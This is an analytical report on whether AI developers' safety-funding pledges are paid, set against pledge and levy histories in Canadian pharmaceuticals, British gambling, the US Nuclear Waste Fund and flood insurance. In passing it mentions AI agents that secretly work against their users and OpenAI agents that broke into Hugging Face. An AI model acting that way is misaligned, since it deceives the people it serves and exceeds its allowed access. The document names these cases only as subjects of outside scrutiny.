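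A new foundation will probably not spend at a constant pace, though. If it paid $1 billion in the first year and doubled that amount each year, its total would pass $25 billion in the fifth. Given its current rate, the Foundation could therefore finish in 2030 or in the second half of the century. A schedule with even rough annual minimums would let outsiders tell which.

The Foundation granted $41 million in 2025, about 0.025% of the value of its interests in OpenAI at the end of that year. EconoTimes reports that those interests were worth about $167 billion, including about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

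This ratio is accurate but a little unfair, because the Foundation received most of its stake in the October reorganisation, only about two months before the year ended. Holding $167 billion for two months is equivalent to holding about $28 billion for the whole year, and $41 million is about 0.15% of that, which is still very low. The $1 billion expected for the following year would be about 0.6% of the stake, if its value didn't change.

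The Foundation also can't fund grants directly with its $167 billion of OpenAI shares. It first has to sell them or borrow against them. Shares in a private company have no open market, and a holder often needs the company's permission to sell. When a company lists on a stock exchange, large holders usually agree to wait some months before selling. After that, they have to sell gradually, because a very large sale would push the price down and leave less for grants. The share rights would take longer to turn into cash, since the Foundation has to convert them into shares before selling.

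That explains why the Foundation couldn't hand over $25 billion at once, but it explains much less well why its safety grants were small. The Foundation could raise $100 million by selling or borrowing against less than 0.1% of its $167 billion stake, and it found $250 million for economic research before any public listing. It chose how to divide the money it could raise between safety and everything else.

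### Anthropic's fund and its founders' promises

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is at an earlier stage. The shares planned for it would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion, three to four times the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment.

Anthropic owns the fund, so shares put into it remain the company's property. The fund's rules could still commit the money securely, but the pledge is not paid until money reaches someone outside Anthropic.

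The plan also required shareholders' approval, which is normal for a transfer of this size because it reduces other investors' share of the company. The announcement alone therefore didn't fulfil the promise. A public listing would give the shares a market price and eventually a market in which to sell them, but grantees would still have to be chosen. Accounts of the fund so far describe what it will receive and report no payments.

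The fund's purpose is also broader than safety. If it held $75 billion and spent 2% a year, it would give away $1.5 billion annually. Safety researchers would receive $150 million if a tenth of that went to safety. If all of it went to medicine, they would receive nothing, and Anthropic could still say that it had benefited the public. Amodei was fair to call the fund a costly choice, since shareholders bear the cost, but the fund can't yet count as spending on safety.

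Anthropic's founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These personal pledges don't bind the company and aren't legally binding on the founders. Each founder can decide when to give and to whom. Someone worth $10 billion who kept the promise over 20 years would give $400 million a year, of which AI safety might receive a good deal or nothing. The founders may well be sincere, but their wealth is mostly in shares, so they face the same obstacles to selling as the OpenAI Foundation.

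### Smaller funds for outside researchers

The smaller programmes are mostly restricted to safety research, and their payments are somewhat easier to trace. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from the companies and philanthropic donors. The fund started its first round of grants in April 2024, for research on evaluating the most capable models, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

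The AI Safety Fund invited further proposals late in 2024 and named 11 recipients in December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* states that they "have received more than $5 million", an average of at least $450,000 each. This is unusually direct evidence of payment. One recipient, Apollo Research, is using its grant to build monitors that look for signs of AI agents secretly working against their users.

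About a year passed between the invitation and the announcement, partly because the Meridian Institute, the nonprofit that ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum had to take over. Meridian also received the $1 million OpenAI grant in 2024, so OpenAI paid at least that much into the fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. The Forum mentions no plans there to refill the fund.

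The fund largely did what it promised, but on a very small scale. Anthropic's safety compute cost an estimated $356 million in half a year, and the fund's second round cost about 1.5% of that. Four of the world's richest technology companies could pay for many such rounds with little effect on their finances.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's Superalignment grants have been paid in full. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, announced $10 million of these grants for outside researchers. Berkeley's $950,000 shows that the programme made at least one large payment, and Kindora found other recent grants with the superalignment label. But the nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million for all purposes in 2024, so it can't have paid the full $10 million that year. The company or Schmidt may have paid the rest directly, or OpenAI may have spread the payments over several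 years. A public list of grants with amounts and payment dates would show whether the full amount was paid.

In May 2024, months after announcing the grants, OpenAI closed the team the programme was named after. University researchers who had already received their money could carry on. Outside grants have this advantage over internal chip quotas because a company can't easily recover money that a university has spent on a doctoral student.

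The terms of OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project favour independent research. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, will administer the grant and that the institute will choose projects through its existing process. OpenAI said it would have no influence on the selection. Grants will usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. The gift makes up about 22% of the fund's £27 million, which BusinessToday converts to $34 million.

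When OpenAI made the gift, it argued that companies are best placed to do alignment research that needs a lot of compute or access to the latest models, while independent researchers can explore other ideas. The Alignment Project funds subjects such as game theory and cryptography, where a good mathematician may need little more than time. If OpenAI is right, a small outside fund can be more useful than its size suggests. But it can't do much to replace experiments on the most advanced models, because its researchers don't have access to those models.

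### Payment in credits and tools

Developers sometimes promise outsiders access to their products instead of money, which makes the amount paid hard to work out. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence for organisations such as water utilities and community banks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that this will consist of subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support. The company's commitment is separate from the Foundation's $1 billion.

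A gift of free services can cost a company less than the value it reports. Suppose OpenAI normally charges $100 for a service that costs it $40 in computing power. If it gives the service away, it can report a $100 gift after spending $40. It also loses $60 of profit if the recipient would otherwise have paid full price, but if the recipient would have bought nothing, it loses only the $40 and may gain a future customer. On these invented numbers, $1 billion of free services could cost as little as $400 million, and subsidised services would cost less because recipients pay part of the price. Reports shouldn't add such help to cash grants as if the two were the same, though it may be just as useful to a water utility whatever it costs OpenAI.

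In April 2026, OpenAI announced a fellowship that gives outside safety researchers a monthly stipend, support with computing costs and credits for OpenAI's models. It runs from September 2026 to February 2027. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), fellows won't have access to the company's internal systems. They can test how released models behave but can't inspect unreleased ones or see how OpenAI trains its models, which limits their research more than a slightly smaller stipend would.

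Very small promises seem to be acted on fastest. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would support outsiders who tested and challenged its policy ideas, and in August it announced grants to 14 projects, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Semafor put the total at $1 million in funding and up to $1 million in credits. The cash averages about $71,000 per project. OpenAI followed through within four months, but the grants were for work on economic opportunity and resilience, not model safety.

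### Whether slow payment is a broken promise

Defenders of these foundations have a good argument that paying out the money takes time. The OpenAI Foundation got most of its stake in October 2025 and was still hiring senior staff in the spring. Spending a billion dollars quickly on organisations nobody has investigated would probably waste much of it, and AI safety may not yet have enough capable groups to use that much money. The deadline for the $1 billion has not passed either. If the report of $1 billion in approvals is correct, the Foundation has moved fast for a charity.

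The Foundation's critics have a stronger case about what the money is for. The $25 billion commitment sets no minimum for safety, and the grants announced so far include more for economic research than for all four areas of AI resilience combined. The commitment does not promise billions for alignment, but the Foundation has done little to prevent people from inferring that from headlines about "AI resilience".

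People also disagree about whether the money is a contribution from OpenAI at all. Observer describes OpenAI as having "granted" the nonprofit a 26% stake. But the nonprofit created the company, so one could equally say that it kept 26% of something it used to control more fully. WTOP News reports that the October agreement "clarified" its stake. On that view, the $25 billion is a plan for using the nonprofit's own property, and it would be a mistake to credit the company with a sacrifice for safety. This affects how much the pledge adds, because the nonprofit already had a charitable mission and would have had to use its wealth for it in some way without the October announcement.

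Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people concentrate on the finances of OpenAI's nonprofit, but that whether its product serves humanity is just as important. Grants are only part of the mission, but OpenAI chose to announce dollar amounts, so it is reasonable to ask what happened to the money.

Independence is a harder problem, because the OpenAI Foundation controls a developer whose models its grantees may need to criticise. The same person chairs the boards of the Foundation and the company, and an OpenAI co-founder leads the resilience programme. Evaluators that refuse developers' money, such as METR, have to decide whether the Foundation counts as a developer. In the Alignment Project, OpenAI pays and a public body chooses who receives the money. The Foundation would avoid much of this difficulty if it adopted the same arrangement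 for testing grants.

Funders outside the companies could also come to depend on the companies' share prices. Alexander Berger, head of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic complete their listings. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that this is a projection rather than a commitment, and it covers all kinds of giving. Coefficient Giving already supports independent scrutiny through a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan argues that as more of this money arrives, such scrutiny will rise and fall with AI companies' valuations.

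If she is right, a crash in AI shares would cut outside safety funding just as the companies were looking to cut their own safety budgets. Donors would also have a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to dislike research that could lower the price of their shares. A foundation can reduce both problems by selling some shares early and investing the proceeds in other assets, though it would have less to give away if the company kept growing.

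## What happened to earlier industry pledges tied to revenue

AI developers made most of their promises less than four years ago, so it is too early to tell how well they will be kept over the long run. Two older pledges, each tied to a percentage of revenue, have longer records. Canada's drug makers promised in the late 1980s to spend a tenth of their sales on research, and British gambling companies for years gave part of their revenue to research on gambling harm and treatment for it. In both cases, a public body published figures that let outsiders track the spending. The drug makers passed their target early, but the percentage they spent later fell. The largest gambling companies came close to their target, and payments dropped as soon as the pledge ended.

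### Canada's drug makers and the 10% promise

In 1987 Canada amended its Patent Act to give brand-name drug companies more time to sell new medicines without competition. Members of the industry's trade association, later known as Rx&D and now as Innovative Medicines Canada, publicly pledged to raise their research and development spending to 10% of sales by 1996, according to PharmaTimes' *Pharma's "nine-year broken pledge to Canada"*. Canada would get this research in return for longer exclusivity, which usually means that patients, insurers and governments pay high prices for longer.

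Parliament also created the Patented Medicine Prices Review Board in 1987 to stop companies charging excessive prices for patented medicines and to report each year on what they spent on research. Every company that sells a patented medicine in Canada must tell the board its Canadian revenue from all medicines and its Canadian research spending. The board divides the research spending by the revenue.

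The definition of research comes from Canadian tax law as it stood on 1 December 1987. A company can count spending that would have earned a research tax credit under those rules, including scientists' wages, laboratory work, improvements to manufacturing and clinical trials up to Phase III, usually the last stage before approval. It can't count market research, sales promotion or routine quality control, and it generally can't count unrestricted grants to universities or shares it buys in young companies.

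The Patented Medicine Prices Review Board's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the ratio for every year since 1988.

| Period | Research as a percentage of sales, year by year |
|---|---|
| 1988–1992 | 6.1, 8.2, 9.3, 9.7, 9.9 |
| 1993–2000 | 10.6, 11.3, 11.7, 11.4, 11.5, 11.5, 10.8, 10.1 |
| 2001–2010 | 9.9, 9.9, 8.8, 8.3, 8.7, 8.1, 8.2, 8.1, 7.5, 6.9 |
| 2011–2024 | 5.6, 5.2, 4.4, 4.3, 4.4, 4.4, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 3.4, 3.4, 3.1, 3.7, 4.1 |

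The companies reached 10% in 1993, three years early, and stayed above it for eight years. They have been below it for the 24 years since. In 2024 they spent C$1.29 billion on research out of sales of C$31.8 billion, about C$1.9 billion short of 10%.

These figures cover every company with a patented medicine on the market, including some that never belonged to the association and so made no pledge. Members did slightly better, spending 8.2% of sales on research in 2010, when the figure for all companies was 6.9%. By 2022 the gap had almost closed, with members at 3.2%, according to the Patented Medicine Prices Review Board's *Annual Report 2022*, and all companies at 3.1%.

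The Pharma Letter, a trade publication, reported that members had missed the 10% target in 20 of the 30 years to 2017, including the last 15 in a row. That count is a bit harsh because five of those years came before the deadline, when the companies had not yet reached the target. From 1996, members met the target for seven years and then missed it for 15.

All companies together spent C$992 million on research in 2011 and about 31% more in 2024, before allowing for inflation. But their sales rose by roughly 80% over the same period. A company can therefore spend more on research every year and still fall further behind a promise set as a share of sales. Canada presumably wanted a percentage so that research would grow along with what Canadians paid for medicines.

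Companies also varied widely around the average. Of the 101 for which the board could calculate a ratio in 2024, 46 reported no research and only 13 spent 10% or more. Even among the 45 companies with Canadian sales above C$90 million, 13 reported none. The association promised only an average, so no company owed a particular amount.

The fairest reading is that the drug makers kept their promise for about a decade and then stopped. They promised to reach 10% by 1996, and they did. The wording that PharmaTimes and the board give doesn't mention any later year, so the industry could argue that it kept the promise in full. But the law gave longer exclusivity to later medicines too, and it seems unlikely that Canadians thought they were getting only a few good years of research in exchange.

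### Whether the definition of research explains the fall

The industry disputes the board's figures. Innovative Medicines Canada (2022) complained that the board's annual report misrepresented the data by relying on "an outdated R&D definition". The complaint is reasonable in principle, because a drug company that once would have run its own laboratory may now buy a stake in a small biotechnology firm, and the 1987 rules generally exclude that investment.

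The closest thing to a test is the association's claim that official figures for 2010 understated its members' research by 20%. Depending on how one reads that percentage, members would have spent either 9.8% of sales or just over 10%, so the definition of research could have decided whether the industry was keeping its promise. But Research Money's *R&D-to-sales ratio for Rx&D members declines* found that most of the additional spending the association cited was not research and development. Even if half of it had counted, the ratio would have been about 9%.

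The same correction would make little difference now, raising the members' 3.2% in 2022 to 4% at most. To have reached 10% in 2024, companies would have needed unreported research worth almost one and a half times what they reported. Newer kinds of spending may have grown that much, but the industry would have to show it. The companies also reached 11.7% in 1995 under the definition they now call outdated.

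Figures from abroad suggest that the companies did most of their research elsewhere. In the board's comparison countries, research spending was about 20% of sales in 2001, 2012 and 2022. In Canada it fell from 9.9% to 3.1% over the same period. The board warns that the foreign figures come from an industry body whose definition may differ, so the two levels aren't directly comparable. But a difference in definitions would not easily explain why the foreign ratio held steady while Canada's fell by two-thirds.

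The board has no power to penalise companies for the shortfall. If a company charges an excessive price, the board can order it to cut the price and repay the extra revenue, and can double the repayment if overcharging was the company's policy. It can also order a company to file missing research figures, but a company that files on time and reports no research has complied with the law. For more than two decades the board has reported to Parliament that the industry is below 10%.

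### Britain's voluntary payments for gambling harm

Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, required every licensed operator to give money each year to research, education or treatment for gambling harm. Because the Commission had no legal power to set the amount, as the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy* explains, an operator could meet the requirement by giving £1.

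GambleAware, the charity that received most of the money, asked each company for at least 0.1% of its gross gambling yield, according to UK Fundraising's *GambleAware received donations & pledges totalling £10.6m*. Gross gambling yield is what customers stake minus what they win back. A company whose customers lost £1 million in a year would be asked for at least £1,000.

GambleAware aimed to raise at least £10 million a year. It received £9.6 million in the year to March 2019, according to its *2018/19 supporters*. It received £10.05 million the following year, and the trade site Affiverse reported that it had passed the target for the first time. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2019), a peer complained that "far too many" gambling companies were failing to contribute even 0.1%.

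Critics often cited the smallest payments. When the government proposed a levy in 2023, it said in *Major reform of gambling laws to protect vulnerable users in smartphone era* that some companies had paid as little as £1. SBC News reported in *GambleAware publishes first RET contributions ahead of statutory levy change* (2024) that one games studio had given £7 and one bookmaker £10 in the first quarter of the financial year.

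These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. A £10 donation is exactly 0.1% of a £10,000 yield, which might be all a very small bookmaker makes in a quarter, and either business could have paid more later in the year. The totals are better evidence. In the year to March 2024, the four largest operators gave GambleAware £46.6 million, or 94% of its donations, according to Focus Gaming News' *GambleAware reports rise in industry donations*. All other donors gave about £3 million in total. The largest operators had roughly half of the commercial market in 2019. If they still did, the other half of the industry gave GambleAware about a fifteenth as much.

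### The larger pledge of 2019

In July 2019 five large gambling operators, William Hill, Bet365, GVC, Flutter and Sky Betting & Gaming, agreed to raise their funding from 0.1% of yield to 1% over four years, and to spend £100 million on treatment in that time. Two of the companies later merged, leaving four.

Jeremy Wright, then the culture secretary, presented the deal to Parliament in *Jeremy Wright's Oral Statement on Gambling*. He acknowledged that many members wanted a compulsory levy, but said legislation would probably take more than a year and the companies' offer would help people sooner. He said the companies would have to report their payments publicly, so "if they are not made we will know", and the government could still impose a levy if the voluntary approach failed.

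The Gambling Commission's *List of organisations for operator contributions* shows what the approved charities and other organisations received from the whole industry.

| Year to March | All approved recipients | GambleAware's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £25.6 million | £19.7 million |
| 2022 | £39.7 million | £34.7 million |
| 2023 | £53.6 million | £46.6 million |
| 2024 | £58.0 million | £50.3 million |
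| 2025 | £36.4 million | £24.3 million |

The companies delivered most, and possibly all, of what they had promised. By Affiverse's figures, the five gave GambleAware about £5 million in the year to March 2020 and £46.6 million four years later, and they may also have given to other charities. They donated £90 million to GambleAware in the last two years of the pledge, so they almost certainly gave the full £100 million. It is less clear whether £100 million went to treatment, since GambleAware also pays for research and publicity campaigns.

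It is also hard to confirm that the companies reached 1%. GambleAware named its donors, but the Commission published totals by recipient, and an outsider would also need each company's British yield. The Gambling Commission put the industry's yield at £16.8 billion in the year to March 2025, including £4.2 billion from lotteries. If the four companies had half of the rest, their yield was about £6.3 billion, and £46.6 million is about 0.7% of that. This estimate could be too low because it uses the following year's yield, an old market share and donations to only one charity. It doesn't show that the companies missed 1%, but Wright's assurance that "we will know" was too optimistic.

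The four-year commitment ended in March 2024, and payments fell by 37% the next year. GambleAware's income from operators more than halved. The government had asked companies to keep up their contributions until the levy began, but it couldn't make them. The operators had some excuse, because they may have felt that they were paying twice for the same months. Public Gaming's *First statutory gambling levy invoices to be issued by UKGC this September* reports that the first levy bills for most companies were based on their business from July 2024 to March 2025.

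Payments were also unpredictable within each year. In the year to March 2023, recipients got £0.7 million between July and September and £36.5 million between January and March. A charity that runs a helpline all year can't easily plan around such uneven payments, even if the annual total is good.

### Why a levy replaced payments that were rising

By the time the government decided on a levy, voluntary payments had grown about fivefold since 2019. The industry's trade body had offered to go further, with all of its online members paying 1% of yield and its casinos 0.4%. Ministers chose a levy instead because they thought the voluntary system was unfair to the companies that paid most, gave recipients no certainty and lacked the trust of many researchers and doctors.

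The dispute over independence was probably the hardest to settle with more money. GambleAware gave the National Health Service (NHS) £1.2 million a year for specialist clinics. In March 2022 NHS England announced that it would stop taking the money that April because of concerns that the gambling industry provided it voluntarily. In *Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators*, the ministerial statement that opened the consultation, Andrew (2023) told Parliament that some researchers had also refused industry money. James Noyes of the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, was quoted in the Hippocratic Post as saying that dozens of clinicians, academics and parliamentarians wanted the arrangement to end.

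The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) described a "perception" that the industry was inappropriately influencing where the money went and how recipients used it. This is a weaker claim than saying that companies had changed anybody's findings. Operators did have a means of influence, though, because each chose which organisations to support. Until 2020 they could choose almost any organisation, and the Commission found that some recipients had no clear link to gambling harm. After that, operators had to choose from an approved list, but they still decided which organisations on it received money and how much.

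Even without interference from companies, readers will trust the research less if the researchers most worried about industry influence refuse the money, because those who remain will tend to be the least worried. The charities still did useful things with the donations. GambleAware commissioned a national helpline that took about 52,000 calls and online chats a year, according to SBC News (2024).

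The industry's side felt it got little credit. Gambling lawyers at Harris Hagan objected in the firm's *White Paper Series* that the government gave more attention to the £1 payments than to the £50 million the trade body's members had given that year. Their complaint about the publicity was reasonable, but they also thought a levy had always been inevitable.

The gambling levy began in April 2025. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Statutory gambling levy* sets out the rates, which apply to the previous year's gross gambling yield.

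| Activity | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and on-course bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting and gaming-machine technical licences | 0.1% |

Society lotteries pay 0.1% on a different base, the National Lottery is exempt, and operators owing less than £10 pay nothing. The £10 minimum would have exempted some of the businesses whose tiny donations had made headlines. An operator that doesn't pay by 1 October can lose its licence.

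The government expected £90 million to £100 million a year. The first year brought in just under £120 million, subject to final checks, according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2025). That is twice what operators gave in the best voluntary year and more than three times what they gave in the last voluntary year. Operators no longer choose the recipients. Half of the money goes to treatment, through the NHS in England and the Scottish and Welsh governments, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. A public research funder will commission most of the research.

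### How the two cases compare

To see why these two pledges turned out differently, we can ask the same five questions that decide whether an AI developer has kept a promise, plus a sixth about the penalty for paying too little.

| | Canadian drug pledge | British voluntary payments | British levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Tax rules of 1987 | Operator's choice until 2020, then an approved list | Set shares for research, prevention and treatment |
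| Base | Each year's sales in Canada | Each year's gambling yield | Previous year's gambling yield |
| Period | 10% by 1996, with nothing said about later years | Every year, with a larger four-year pledge to March 2024 | Every year, with a review within five years |
| Whether the money was extra | Unknown, though the ratio nearly doubled by 1995 | Probably, since payments grew about fivefold | Yes, compared with the voluntary payments |
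| Who checks | A public board, from companies' filings | The regulator, from recipients' returns | The regulator, which sends the bills |
| Penalty for paying too little | None | None, but ministers could legislate | Suspension or loss of licence |

The voluntary schemes differed most importantly in how much leverage the government kept. Canada gave the companies longer exclusivity at the start and then relied on their goodwill. Britain kept the threat of a levy throughout the four years, and the big operators paid. They also had reputations to repair, so the threat may not fully explain their payments. But the smaller operators, which had promised nothing, gave far less under the same threat, so it seems to have worked best on companies that ministers could name.

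### What this suggests about AI developers

For ten years in Canada and four in Britain, companies that made a numerical promise in public spent roughly what they had promised. Two well-documented cases are too few to show how often companies keep such promises, but they are a reason to expect an AI developer to make at least some effort to meet a specific target, particularly while people are watching.

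They are also a reason to look at what happens after the target date. A developer could easily say if it meant a pledge to be permanent, but OpenAI's compute pledge runs only to mid-2027. Even if the company shows it delivered the full amount by then, the Canadian record gives little reason to assume it will spend as much in 2028.

Canada's experience suggests that publishing a number may not be enough. The board had legal powers to collect the data, used a fixed definition and reported to Parliament every year, yet the ratio fell for most of three decades. Anthropic's figure for safety compute has none of these advantages so far, because the company chose the definition itself and publishes voluntarily. Britain's operators raised their payments while ministers were threatening a levy, which suggests that proposals for levies on AI companies might do some good even if no legislature adopts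 one.

Keeping the Canadian definition fixed made the fall in research spending easy to see, but it also meant the industry could always argue that the definition was out of date. An AI developer could avoid this problem by publishing its safety spending under both the original definition and a newer one.

The comparison with AI fails in several respects. Drug companies need research to develop products, and Canada was mainly asking them to do more of it in Canada. An AI developer has much less commercial reason to study how to control systems that don't exist yet, so its promise may be harder to keep. Gambling companies gave cash to outsiders who could count it. Their payments are a decent comparison for grants by the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's planned fund, but a poor one for chips that a company lends to its own staff.

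Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster than British gambling yield, which rose by 7.3% in the year to March 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. A charity can plan around a percentage of gambling yield, but 1% of Anthropic's revenue might be too little for a serious research programme one year and more than its recipients could sensibly spend the next.

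It should be easier to tell which company broke an AI promise. An industry average could conceal a drug company that did no research in Canada, and 46 companies reported none in 2024. OpenAI made its 20% compute pledge alone, so any failure to provide the compute would clearly be its own.

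## How self-financed public programmes shift costs, cross-subsidise and run short

Britain's levy obliged gambling companies to pay, but compulsory payment doesn't guarantee that a programme will have enough money or spend it on what people paid for. Congress expects several American programmes to fund themselves mainly through fees, premiums or guarantees instead of taxes, and their financial accounts are much more detailed than any AI developer's. One of these programmes has collected billions of dollars without delivering its service, and another has had to borrow to keep paying claims.

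### Why governments charge fees

A user fee is a charge for a government service beyond what the public normally gets, such as entry to a national park or the inspection of a ship. US federal agencies collected $233 billion in user fees in 2007, 69% more than in 1999, according to *Federal User Fees* (2008), a design guide from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

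GAO bases its case for fees mostly on who benefits. If the people who use a service pay for it, other taxpayers don't have to, and users have a reason to ask only for as much as they think is worth paying for. On this principle, taxes should pay for national defence, because it protects everybody, and postage should pay for nearly all the postal service. When the government reviews a new medicine, both the drug company and the public benefit, so fees and taxes share the cost.

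Real programmes are rarely so easy to divide. Meat inspection protects the public from disease, but it also lets companies advertise their products as inspected, and GAO says the public's share of the benefit is hard to quantify. An agency that overestimates this share subsidises the industry, while one that underestimates it makes companies pay for a benefit everyone receives.

A fee also has to keep up with costs. When GAO wrote its guide, the federal tax on motor fuel had been 18.4 cents a gallon for 15 years, and inflation had reduced its value. A fee set as a percentage can also stop matching costs. Shippers pay 0.125% of the value of their cargo towards maintaining harbours, and in 2007 this raised over $506 million more than the government spent on maintenance, because trade had grown faster than spending.

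Some compulsory fees still depend on the payer's honesty. The National Park Service charged companies that flew tourists over certain parks, but it couldn't verify the flights, so it relied on the operators to report them and pay, and only some of them did.

### Cost shifting: the Nuclear Waste Fund

Cost shifting happens when a cost moves from the party that promised to bear it to someone else. Nuclear waste is one example. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the owners of nuclear power stations responsible for the full cost of disposing of their spent fuel. According to a court opinion published by FindLaw, they had to pay a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, plus an initial charge for older waste. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year would have contributed about $10, and the fee raised about $750 million a year nationally.

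In return, the Department of Energy promised to begin taking the fuel away by 31 January 1998. It still hasn't taken any under these contracts, and almost 100,000 tonnes remain at the power stations (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026, *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*). Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to investigate in 1987 and approved it in 2002, but the state's opposition has kept Congress from funding the project since 2010. In August 2026 it was still unfunded and still the only site the law authorised for permanent disposal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

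The fees went into a special Treasury account, the Nuclear Waste Fund. However, the department can't spend them unless Congress appropriates the money, as Bearden (2015) told a House committee. The law therefore reserved the money for waste disposal without ensuring that anyone would spend it.

Power companies and state utility regulators eventually sued over the fee. In November 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not keep charging for disposal while it had no viable alternative to Yucca Mountain (*National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, Environmental Law Reporter, 2013). Collection stopped on 16 May 2014 (Tubb, *DOE Can’t Collect Fees for Not Managing Nuclear Waste*, 2014).

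The fund has still kept growing because it earns interest. The figures below are from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*.

| 1983 to September 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Received from commercial nuclear power | 21.8 |
| Interest and other investment income | 37.3 |
| Received from the government for defence waste | 3.8 |
| Spent on the waste programme | 11.5 |
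| Balance | 51.4 |

In the year to September 2025, the fund took in $1.96 billion and the waste programme spent $22 million, or about 1% of that. The fund holds its balance in Treasury securities, so the government has in effect borrowed the money for its general spending and will have to raise it again when a repository is built.

Meanwhile, power companies have had to store the fuel themselves and have sued the government for the cost. By the end of September 2025, the government had paid them $12.2 billion in damages, including $1.12 billion in the previous 12 months, according to the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The total is more than the programme has spent on trying to dispose of the waste.

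The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Fund* explains that the government pays the damages from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for claims against it, and not from the Nuclear Waste Fund. This moved the cost from users of nuclear electricity to taxpayers in general, including those who have never used any. Many people have therefore paid twice, through their electricity bills and through their taxes.

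The budget rules probably prolong the problem. Congress has to vote every year for money to build a repository, but the damages are paid without a vote. A legislator who wants to avoid a fight with Nevada can let the payments continue without having to support them.

Delay has also made the bill much larger. Cawley (2015) told Congress that the government had paid $5.3 billion and expected to owe another $23.7 billion, for a total of $29 billion, provided that it could start accepting waste within ten years. Ten years later, the department's estimate was $50.8 billion to $56.5 billion, and even that holds only if Congress changes the law and pays for temporary storage.

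The fee worked as a way to collect money, but the programme had no reliable way to turn that money into a repository. Most owners paid what they owed, although about $2.8 billion in charges for fuel used before April 1983, including interest, was still unpaid at the end of 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025*.

The fund's accounts are also in good order. The accounting firm KPMG concluded that the fund's 2025 financial statements were fair in all material respects and found no breach of the rules it tested, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund’s Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025). KPMG's main criticism concerned who had access to the fund's computer systems. A financial audit can confirm that the account holds $51.4 billion, but it does not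 test whether the fund has disposed of any waste.

For new reactors, the government has weakened its promise. Bowen and Ponangi found that the department began using a different contract about 17 years ago. The new contract gives the department until ten years after a reactor's licence expires to finish taking the fuel, or about 70 years after a typical reactor opens. It also excuses the department if Congress fails to act, and otherwise caps damages for missing the deadline at $5 million a year in 2008 dollars. Bowen and Ponangi call the changes understandable as a way to limit the government's losses, but the department doesn't seem to have ever explained them. The changes made it cheaper for the government to break its promise and left the waste to later generations.

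### Cross-subsidy and underfunding: flood insurance

Charging someone too little can result in cross-subsidy or underfunding, which have different consequences. Suppose a house by a river can expect flood damage averaging $3,000 a year, and a house on a hill $1,000. If each owner pays $2,000, the insurer has enough money, but the owner on the hill is cross-subsidising the neighbour by paying a third of the neighbour's costs. If the owner by the river pays $1,500 and the owner on the hill pays $1,000, nobody is overcharged, but the insurer is underfunded by $1,500 a year.

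The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the National Flood Insurance Program, has let some properties keep rates based on old flood maps after new maps came out. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* describes this "grandfathering" as a cross-subsidy. An owner whose house turned out to be riskier than FEMA had thought could keep paying the old rate while other policyholders helped cover the difference.

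The programme is underfunded because Congress has asked it both to keep insurance affordable and to remain solvent. GAO found that the emphasis on affordability, together with major floods since 2005, had left it without enough premium income to pay claims. Part of the cost of flooding has therefore passed from property owners to taxpayers.

Floods make this kind of shortfall hard to notice in time. For example, a programme might pay $1 billion in claims in each of nine years and $31 billion in the tenth, an average of $4 billion a year. If it collected $3 billion a year in premiums, it would report a $2 billion surplus for nine years in a row, and an observer in the eighth year would probably call it well run. In the tenth year it would lose $28 billion, having saved only $18 billion.

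The National Flood Insurance Program borrowed $16.6 billion from the Treasury in the 2006 fiscal year, after hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma, according to EESI, an environmental policy group. In October 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt so that it could pay claims from hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. The programme borrowed another $2 billion in February 2025. By March 2026 it owed $22.525 billion and could borrow only $7.9 billion more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). Another year like 2006 would push its debt past the borrowing limit, and Congress would have to raise the limit, cancel more debt or leave claims unpaid.

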